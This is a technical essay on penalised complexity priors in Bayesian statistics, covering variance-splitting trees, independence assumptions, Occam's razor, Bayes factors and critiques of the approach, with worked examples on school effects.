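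How much the objection matters depends on the model. The lags of an autoregressive process are ordered in time, and the limits of what data can reveal guide the treatment of a random field. Schools and examiners have no natural order, but the order doesn't affect their prior. If the analyst adds schools to a model that already contains examiners, the rescaled distance is σ₁ whatever σ₂ is. If the analyst adds examiners second, it is σ₂ whatever σ₁ is. With constant rates, both orders therefore give independent exponential priors. This is the best justification for the usual practice, though it doesn't remove the low density near the model with neither effect. The objection is strongest when the distance for one parameter depends on the others, because a different order can then give a different prior.

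### Splitting a total variance down a tree

Another drawback of independent priors is that each added component makes the whole model more variable before any data arrive. Suppose the prior for every random effect satisfies Prob(σ > 1) = 0.01. The standard deviation of the sum of the effects, averaged over the prior, is then 0.31 with one effect and 0.97 with ten.

Simpson and colleagues avoid this in their model of the log odds of a heart attack by setting one prior on the total and then dividing that total.

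1. They expect most predicted probabilities to be between 5% and 95%, which corresponds to log odds between −2.94 and 2.94. Dividing 2.94 by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of 1.5 for all the risk factors together. Dividing again by 0.31 gives the limit $U$ = 4.84, with α = 0.01.
2. They divide the total variance among age, blood pressure and cholesterol with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that sum to one. The base gives each a third.
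3. They divide each factor's variance between a straight line and a curve. The base for the curve's share, $\varphi_1$ in the case of age, is zero.

Multiplying the proportions along a branch gives a component's share of the total variance. If age accounts for a third of the variance and a tenth of that belongs to the curve, the straight-line effect accounts for 30% of the total and the curve for about 3%.

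The prior on the weights depends on the curves' shares, though only slightly in this example, and the computer has to update it whenever those shares change. Simpson and colleagues approximate it with a quadratic expansion in the logarithms of the weights' ratios. Other coordinates would give a different approximation, and they "happily give up" full invariance in return for a prior that reflects the structure of the model. They report estimates comparable to those of an earlier analysis with vague priors, so the example shows that the method is workable but not that it predicts better.

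*Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters* generalises the example. The analyst draws a tree that splits the random effects into smaller and smaller groups until each effect is on its own. The prior for a split may depend on the splits below it but not on those in other branches, so the proportions in separate branches are independent. A prior on the total variance, which may depend on the proportions, completes the joint prior. The analyst can use existing knowledge for some splits and express ignorance about others. The R package *makemyprior* (2021) implements the method and also allows several separate trees with independent priors. In a genetics example from its documentation, an analyst might first separate genetic from other variation, then divide the genetic part into additive, dominance and mutation effects, which are hard to tell apart from data.

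The shape of the tree is itself prior information. Add a third effect to the school test, for the day on which pupils sat it, and make every split uniform. The probability that schools account for less than a tenth of the total variance then depends on where they are in the tree:

| Position of the schools | Prob(share below 10%) |
|---|---|
| Alone on one side of the first split | 10% |
| In a single three-way split with examiners and days | 19% |
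| Split from examiners after the first split has separated off days | 33% |

Two analysts who both claim ignorance at every split can therefore disagree by a factor of three. Shares also mean little unless the components have comparable scales, so in 2025 Ferrari and Ventrucci worked out how to standardise linear effects for this purpose.

### Do analysts defend independence?

Most recent users choose a convenient set of parameters and give them independent priors. The Swiss study of heat deaths by Chen and colleagues and *Joint Bayesian models* both use the smooth share φ for their maps. Ripstein and colleagues use the random-field prior of Fuglstad and colleagues and add a separate exponential prior for overdispersion, without explaining why overdispersion should be independent of the spatial parameters. Their flatter prior on overdispersion acts informally like a split in a tree, but an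 actual split would have made the preferred share explicit.

Cefalo, Calculli and Pollice (2026), in *Modelling Access to Violence Against Women Support Centres in Apulia*, argue for independent priors. They model how many women from each of 256 Italian municipalities sought help each year from 2021 to 2024. Their regional effect has three hyperparameters: a scale σ, a correlation $r$ between successive years, and a spatial parameter for how strongly neighbouring municipalities resemble each other. They write the joint prior as a product of conditional priors, show that neither the KLD for $r$ nor the KLD for the spatial parameter depends on the other two hyperparameters, and conclude that all three are independent.

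A distance that does not depend on σ makes the priors on $r$ and σ independent only if the penalty rate does not depend on σ either. Cefalo and colleagues use constant rates, so their priors are independent. But their σ measures the new variation that enters each year, and the overall standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 25% larger than σ at their posterior mean of $r$ = 0.60. A change in $r$ therefore alters both the size of the effect and how strongly it persists from year to year, and the prior penalises both. Cefalo and colleagues give $|r|$ an 80% probability of being at most 0.4, which leaves a 0.03% probability that it exceeds 0.9. Sørbye and Rue, whose result they say they extend, hold the overall variance fixed, and the same 80% statement would then leave a 0.7% probability that $|r|$ exceeds 0.9.

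Their comparison of priors can't test whether independence is reasonable, since every version assumes it. The prior on the spatial parameter mattered little, though. On a score of predictive fit where lower is better, their preferred spatial model scored 3,910.0 and 3,910.3 with two PC priors and 3,910.7 with a uniform prior, while a model with no regional effect scored 4,803.8.

*A Proper Random Walk Spline Model for Bayesian Smoothing* assumes that the range and the precision are independent, and this assumption affects the prior. In continuous form, its spline is a one-dimensional Matérn field, so the method of Fuglstad and colleagues also applies. Their method compares curves with the same local roughness, while the spline paper compares curves with the same overall σ. If both priors give the range a 10% probability of being less than half the length of the domain, the median range is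 about 1.1 domain lengths under the spline paper's prior and about 5.5 under Fuglstad and colleagues' prior.

Independent priors on σ and the range also favour a constant curve rather than the ordinary spline, which the paper names as its base model. If σ stays fixed while the range grows, the curve flattens towards a constant. It approaches the ordinary spline only if σ grows too. This may partly explain why the new model did better than the ordinary spline on a flat signal in the paper's simulations. When no data were missing, its typical error was 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the spline.

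Robert and Rousseau warn that treating the components of a parameter as independent is an assumption and may be a poor one. For the spline, assuming that σ is independent of the range is different from assuming that local roughness is independent of the range. To defend independent priors, an analyst has to say what each parameter controls while the others stay fixed.

| Way of completing the prior | Added assumption | What stays invariant | Typical failure |
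|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on level sets | the coordinates, and for correlation matrices the order of the variables | the exponential distribution of the joint distance | zero density for removing one effect while others remain |
| Separate meanings, independent priors | an opinion about one parameter does not depend on the others | the prior, when the analyst relabels one parameter on its own | a parameter that also changes something else, such as $r$ and the overall variance |
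| Ordered departures | the order, what each step holds fixed, and how the rates vary | the prior at each step, when the analyst relabels only the new parameter | too much shrinkage of a late step that matters, such as a large second lag |
| Variance tree | the shape of the tree and a prior for each split | the prior on total variance, when the analyst adds a component | shares that depend on where a component is in the tree |

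## Whether the construction captures Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the reason that Simpson and colleagues give for making the density of a PC prior fall with distance from the base model. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before seeing the data, we should prefer simpler versions of a component to more complex ones.
2. The base model is the simplest version.
3. The complexity of any other version is the information lost when the base model replaces it.
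4. So the prior density should fall as that loss grows.

They argue for only part of this. For the first premise they "invoke the principle of parsimony" and offer little further defence. Simpson's *Priors part 4* comes closest to one, arguing that data correct a model that is too simple more easily than one that is too complex, and that the prior should partly offset this difference. The second premise is a stipulation, because the analyst chooses the base model. They support the third by saying that the razor is asymmetric and so needs an asymmetric measure, but this doesn't determine the direction of the divergence. The conclusion requires only that the density fall with distance from the base model. Its exponential shape comes from a separate convention that the density falls at a constant relative rate.

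Turning a preference for a model into a higher density requires a further choice. A continuous prior gives no single value of σ positive probability, so the preference must be between ranges of values, and one has to choose which ranges to compare. Simpson and colleagues compare ranges of equal width on the distance scale. For the schools, with the scale statement Prob(σ > 100) = 0.01, σ is 2.5 times as likely to lie between 0 and 1 point as between 20 and 21. Someone who thinks in ratios would instead compare the range from 1 to 2 points with that from 10 to 20, and under the same prior the second is more than five times as probable as the first. The preference for small values therefore depends on the third premise, which sets the scale. It is also mild, since this prior gives σ a 95% probability of exceeding one point.

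The principle says to prefer the simpler model "until there is enough support" for another, and the construction does give "enough" a definite meaning. Suppose the data come from a version at distance $d$ from an ordinary base model. On average, $n$ observations provide $nd^2/2$ nits of evidence for that version over the base. The prior density is lower there by a factor of $e^{\lambda d}$, which is worth $\lambda d$ nits. The evidence outweighs the penalty when

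$$n > \frac{2\lambda}{d}$$

The smaller the departure from the base model, the more data it takes to overcome the penalty. For Student-t errors with a prior median of ν = 10, λ is about 5.1, and overcoming the penalty takes about 75 observations if the true ν is 10 and more than 800 if it is 100.

### Positive probability for exact laws

In the 1920s, the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a more literal version of the razor. Scientists come to believe exact laws, such as that gravity weakens with the square of distance. If the exponent had a continuous prior, the value 2 would start with probability zero, and no data could raise it. Wrinch and Jeffreys therefore supposed that the possible laws can be listed in order of simplicity, each with a positive prior probability that is higher for simpler laws. The probabilities might be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so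 on, which add up to one.

A PC prior gives the exact base model probability zero, which is what they wanted to avoid. How much this matters depends on whether the base model could be exactly true. In physics, an exponent of exactly 2 is a serious hypothesis. But hardly anyone thinks that eight real schools have identical means, so an analyst comparing them would want only a statement about small differences.

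Wrinch and Jeffreys's version also makes a claim about the world, that simple laws are more often true. The statistician David Bickel gives an example in which there is a reason for such a claim. The hypotheses concern which balls an urn contains, and putting more balls into the urn takes more coincidences, so configurations with fewer balls are more probable before anyone draws from it. Bickel notes that this information orders the prior probabilities without determining them. Similarly, the razor makes the density of a PC prior fall with distance from the base model but does not determine how fast. However, the PC prior lacks a mechanism like the urn's, because nothing known about schools makes small differences between them require fewer coincidences than large ones.

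### Short descriptions

Other formal versions measure simplicity by the length of a description. Under minimum message length, which Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced in 1968, the analyst imagines sending the data in a message with two parts. The first part states a model, and the second encodes the data with that model's help. The best model is the one with the shortest total message. In bits, the length is

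$$-\log_2 \text{Prob}(\text{model}) - \log_2 \text{Prob}(\text{data}\mid\text{model})$$

Ray Solomonoff's prior, from the 1960s, instead derives probabilities from the lengths of computer programs. Each program that could generate the data gets a weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is its length in bits.

We can translate a PC prior into this language. With the school prior above, a message that states σ to a fixed precision needs one more bit for every 15 points of σ, because the density halves every 15 points. A constant-rate penalty therefore adds the same length to the message for each unit of distance. The distance also has a meaning in coding, since the KLD from the flexible model to the base is the average extra length of a message about data from the flexible model when the sender uses a code designed for the base.

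But this extra length concerns the data, whereas Solomonoff's $L$ is the length of the hypothesis. The two lengths can differ greatly as measures of complexity. An autocorrelation of 0.5 takes fewer symbols to write down than one of 0.4937, so a program containing it can be shorter. Under a PC prior, both values have almost the same density because they lead to almost the same predictions. This is an advantage for a statistician, who has no reason to favour round numbers.

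PC priors depend on the choice of base model, just as description length depends on the choice of programming language. The choice of base matters more, because changing the language alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits, whereas changing the base of an autoregressive process from ρ = 0 to ρ = 1 can reverse the whole order of complexity.

### A penalty without a prior preference

Bayesian model comparison penalises flexibility even if the analyst considers both models equally probable. Take one observation, $y = 1$, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The first model says that the mean is zero. The second allows any mean and gives it a $N(0, 10^2)$ prior, so it predicts that $y$ follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 101. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the densities that the two models gave to the observed value:

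$$B_{01} = \frac{N(1;\,0,\,1)}{N(1;\,0,\,101)} = \frac{0.242}{0.0395} \approx 6.1$$

The flexible model can fit the observation better. With its mean at 1, the density is 0.399, or 1.65 times the density under a mean of zero. But its predictions are spread over values from about −20 to 20, which lowers its density at the observation by a factor of about 10. Statisticians often call this penalty the automatic Occam's razor. If $y$ had been 3, the better fit would have outweighed the penalty, and the data would have favoured the flexible model by nearly 9 to 1.

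It depends heavily on how widely the flexible model spreads its predictions, as can be seen by keeping the observation fixed and changing the prior for the mean. The last two rows use PC priors, for which the distance from the base model is the absolute value of the mean.

| Prior on the mean in the flexible model | Odds in favour of a zero mean |
|---|---|
| $N(0, 1)$ | 1.1 to 1 |
| $N(0, 10^2)$ | 6.1 to 1 |
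| $N(0, 100^2)$ | 61 to 1 |
| PC prior, λ = 0.1 | 5.4 to 1 |
| PC prior, λ = 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

An analyst who picks $N(0, 100^2)$ to be cautious makes the Bayes factor in favour of the simple model ten times larger than it would be under $N(0, 10^2)$. This sensitivity is one reason Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'*, think Bayes factors depend so much on arbitrary aspects of a model that they are useless.

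In the PC rows, a larger λ looks like a stricter razor in estimation, since it holds the mean closer to zero, but it lowers the odds in favour of a zero mean when the base model is tested. This happens because a strongly penalised model makes nearly the same predictions as the base, so the data provide little evidence to distinguish them.

### Does the prior count the razor twice?

A prior that penalises flexibility may seem excessive if the likelihood already does. To see the effect of both penalties, suppose that there are eight schools with 25 pupils each, the overall average is known, and the school averages scatter exactly as much as chance predicts, with a standard error of 20 points. The table gives the factor by which σ = 0 is favoured over each alternative, using the PC prior with Prob(σ > 100) = 0.01.

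| Alternative σ (points) | Factor from the likelihood | Factor from the prior | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 25 | 6.3 | 160 |

The prior and the likelihood both favour simpler models. Multiplying them is just Bayes' theorem, and it isn't double counting in the usual sense because the prior uses no data. But the prior still needs its own justification. It can't be that flexible models put probability on outcomes that don't occur, because the likelihood already penalises them for that.

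One good reason for a prior penalty is that the automatic razor is weak when there are few groups. With an unknown overall average, doubling an already large σ divides the likelihood by only four if there are three schools, compared with 128 if there are eight. Under a flat prior, the posterior for σ with three schools falls off so slowly that its mean is infinite, which explains the unreasonably long tail that Gelman found in the coaching data. The exponential prior removes that tail. In a model with many components, several are likely to have little data of their own, and a prior penalty is useful for those.

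A second reason would be information that differences between schools are usually small. An analyst who has this information can express it through the scale statement, but the prior then represents the analyst's belief and does not depend on Occam's razor.

### Testing the base model

Simpson and colleagues prove that Bayes factors under priors like theirs are consistent, at least for direct observations of a single component. If the base is true, the Bayes factor in its favour grows without limit as data accumulate, and if the base is false, it goes to zero. The growth is slow, and a simple identity shows why. For a continuous prior on the distance, the Bayes factor for the base is the height of the posterior density at the base divided by the height of the prior density there:

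$$B_{01} = \frac{\pi(d=0\mid y)}{\pi(d=0)} = \frac{\pi(d=0\mid y)}{\lambda}$$

When the base model is true, the posterior in a well-behaved model narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Its total probability stays at one, so its height grows like $\sqrt n$, and so does the evidence for the base model. The surprising result in the earlier table comes from the λ in the denominator.

For a Gaussian mean with unit noise and a PC prior with λ = 1, direct calculation gives these odds.

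| Observations | Sample mean exactly 0 | Sample mean 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 to 1 for the base | 5.4 to 1 for the base |
| 1,000 | 26 to 1 for the base | 5.3 to 1 against |
| 10,000 | 80 to 1 for the base | about 6 × 10¹⁹ to 1 against |

The middle column shows the strongest possible evidence for the base. A hundred times as much data makes the evidence for a true base only about ten times stronger, whereas the evidence against a false one soon becomes overwhelming. A prior penalty can offset some of this asymmetry at a given sample size, but it cannot change the rates because it does not grow with $n$.

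For random effects the growth is even slower. The theorem assumes that the analyst observes the component directly, but pupils' scores are noisy and, near the base, provide information about σ² rather than σ. The posterior for σ therefore narrows only with the fourth root of the number of schools. With eight schools whose averages scatter exactly as chance predicts, the prior from the previous table gives odds of 1.7 to 1 in favour of identical schools. With 800 such schools the odds are only about 5 to 1. A follower of Wrinch and Jeffreys who gave identical schools a prior probability of one half, and spread the other half according to the PC prior, would reach a posterior probability of 63% with eight schools and 83% with 800.

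The non-local priors of Johnson and Rossell make evidence for a true base model grow faster because their density vanishes at the base. If the density of $d$ behaves like $d^k$ there, the evidence grows like $n^{(1+k)/2}$ in a well-behaved model. With $k = 2$, a hundred times as much data makes the evidence a thousand times stronger. The preprint's appendix gives the exponent as ½ + k, which is too large for positive $k$.

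Simpson and colleagues advise against using PC priors directly for tests, because the uneven rates suggest poor performance in samples of ordinary size. They point instead to a proposal by the statistician José-Miguel Bernardo, who thought that Bayes factors address the wrong question. Bernardo would choose a function that measures the loss from using the base when some other version is true, average it over the posterior, and keep the base if the expected loss is small. He used reference priors for this, and Simpson and colleagues suggest that PC priors could replace them. PC priors fit this approach well because the KLD already measures the loss from using the base, and σ = 0 does not need a positive probability. Robert and Rousseau call Bernardo's approach under-exploited. They also report that Simpson opposed testing itself in a 2016 conference talk, which would explain why the paper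 does not develop the idea.

### Is the razor doing any work?

Robert and Rousseau call Occam's razor "a vague notion proposed by a medieval monk in England" and write that they could easily live without the constant references to it. Yet they support a prior on the distance from the base model, partly because it gives the razor a fairly definite meaning.

The analyst's choice of base model, distance and falling density determines the prior, so the word "razor" adds nothing to the formulas. Dropping the word would remove the stated reason for the falling density, and the analyst would have to give another, such as better prediction or knowledge that large effects are rare. This would be an improvement, because the paper does not defend the razor itself.

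Their deeper worry is that a PC prior may only extend a first-guess prior to a larger family of models. On this view, the analyst starts with a guess, the base model, and surrounds it with alternatives that become less probable with distance from it. That is a fair description of the construction, but it counts against PC priors only if they were meant to provide a new foundation for reference priors. Simpson and colleagues write that they do not claim their priors are optimal or unique, or that their principles are universal.

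### The case against penalising complexity

Other critics object to the razor itself. In *Bayes, Jeffreys, Prior Distributions and the Philosophy of Statistics*, Gelman (2009) reports that he has almost never heard a social scientist object to including a variable or an interaction, and that the serious complaints are about factors a model leaves out. In social science, Gelman considers the razor irrelevant at best, and at worst a reason to accept models that lack features the data could have revealed. He suspects that Jeffreys and later writers prefer simplicity partly because of physics, where the best models are simple.

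Gelman quotes the doctoral thesis of Radford Neal, a statistician and computer scientist. Neal accepts that a simple model will sometimes outperform a complex one, but thinks that deliberately limiting complexity is "not fruitful when the problem is evidently complex". He thinks the right response is to find out what made the simple model do well and build that into a different complex model. Gelman and Shalizi repeat the quotation in a footnote, where they reject the psychologist John Kruschke's view that penalising complex models, automatically or otherwise, is desirable.

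Most of this criticism does not apply to PC priors, although it seems to contradict the approach. The same rejoinder lists, among the things that matter in applied statistics, that estimation "must be regularized to avoid overfitting". Regularising means pulling estimates away from extreme values that the data only weakly support. So Gelman and Shalizi object to choosing small models, but not to restraining the estimates in large ones. A PC prior keeps every component in the model and restrains it. Simpson and colleagues also quote with approval the statistician Jimmie Savage's advice to build models "as big as elephants".

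Simpson and colleagues' approach to sparse regression also fits Neal's advice, because they kept all the coefficients and changed the prior instead of using fewer variables.

Disagreement remains about values of σ near zero. Gelman's weakly informative priors rule out implausible values, which is a reason for a thin tail but not for preferring σ = 0 to σ = 10. When both priors satisfy Prob(σ > 100) = 0.01, the density at σ = 10 is 3% lower than at zero under a half-normal prior and 37% lower under the PC prior. Implausibility alone would justify the smaller drop, but only a preference for simplicity or some evidence about schools would justify the larger one. The difference hardly matters when the data are informative, but it could matter with three schools. In that case, Gelman's question of why anyone should lean towards a model that nobody believes has no good answer in terms of truth.

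Dunson (2017) warned against underfitting in *Toward automated prior choice* and, according to Simpson and colleagues, also observed that the trend for penalising complexity extends over all of modern statistics and data science. Every penalty risks underfitting, but the constant rate limits that risk. Suppose there is one observation $y$ with unit noise, and the prior gives the mean a 5% probability of being more than 3 away from zero. With an exponential prior on the distance, λ is about 1, and the most probable mean is $y - 1$ for any $y$ above 1. With a half-normal prior on the distance, the most probable mean is about $0.70y$.

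| Observation | Exponential | Half-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 19.0 | 14.0 |

The exponential prior shrinks all large effects by the same amount, whereas the half-normal prior shrinks larger effects by more. Setting the limit too low therefore does much more harm under the half-normal prior. This is consistent with the trouble Simpson and colleagues had with half-normal priors. The constant rate therefore meets Dunson's objection for large effects but not for small ones. With an observation of 0.8, the most probable mean under the exponential prior is zero, which is underfitting if the true mean is 0.8.

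### Truth, prediction and communication

Much of this dispute comes from running together different reasons for using a prior.

The first is that the prior is true, in the sense that it describes what the analyst believes or how often such effects occur. Wrinch and Jeffreys defended simplicity this way. One could defend a PC prior the same way, for instance by collecting estimates of σ from many earlier school studies and checking that small values are the most common. Simpson and colleagues don't attempt this, and appealing to Occam's razor can't replace such evidence.

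The second reason is prediction, which Simpson and colleagues give as their aim. A prior can improve predictions even if nobody believes it, just as pulling a school's average towards the district's can improve the forecast for next year. Simpson says in a footnote to *Priors part 4* ("It is not enough to be pure, you actually have to work") that this kind of justification has to come from theory and experiments.

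Gelman and Shalizi report an objection by Richard Morey and colleagues, who argue that if priors are mere devices for regularisation, the posterior loses its interpretation too. Suppose an analyst adopts the exponential prior for σ only because it prevents overfitting, and then finds a 60% posterior probability that σ is below 10 points. That figure isn't the analyst's degree of belief, because the prior didn't represent the analyst's beliefs. Checking the scale statement against one's actual opinion partly answers the objection. Someone who thinks that σ is as likely to be below 15 points as above it, and has a 1% chance of exceeding 100, can read the posterior as a degree of belief.

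Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, identify a related tension. A prior that encodes true information about schools should not depend on how anyone measures them, yet nearly all common methods for choosing priors implicitly assume a particular kind of data. PC priors for random effects avoid this dependence because the distance compares hidden deviations. But how strongly the prior affects the results still depends on the measurements. With the 100-point limit, the penalty on σ = 20 is 0.92 nits. If σ is 20, six schools with 25 pupils each provide that much evidence on average, but with four pupils each it takes about 160 schools. The same prior has little influence in one district and is close to decisive in another, so anyone who defends it by its predictions has to consider the data it will be used with.

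The third reason is communication, since Simpson and colleagues wrote down their principles so that a reader could see exactly what information the prior contains. *Priors part 4* adds that critics can then tell whether the principles are relevant to their problem. The paper cites the statistician Lucien Le Cam's advice not to trust any principle, along with a joke attributed to Groucho Marx about having other principles for people who dislike these. On this view the razor need not be true as long as it is stated clearly enough for someone to disagree with it, and Robert and Rousseau's detailed objections suggest that it was. Robert and Rousseau see nothing wrong with an influential prior and think that users mainly need a way to calibrate the result, which the scale statement provides.

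Simpson and colleagues make the modest claim that their priors are "better than doing nothing at all". This claim rests on prediction and communication, and does not require simple models to be true more often. In 2014, "doing nothing" meant accepting a software default or copying a prior from an earlier paper, and it is easy to defend the claim that their priors improve on either. The claim is much weaker when the alternative is a half-Cauchy or half-normal prior scaled with equal care, because using such a prior is not doing nothing.
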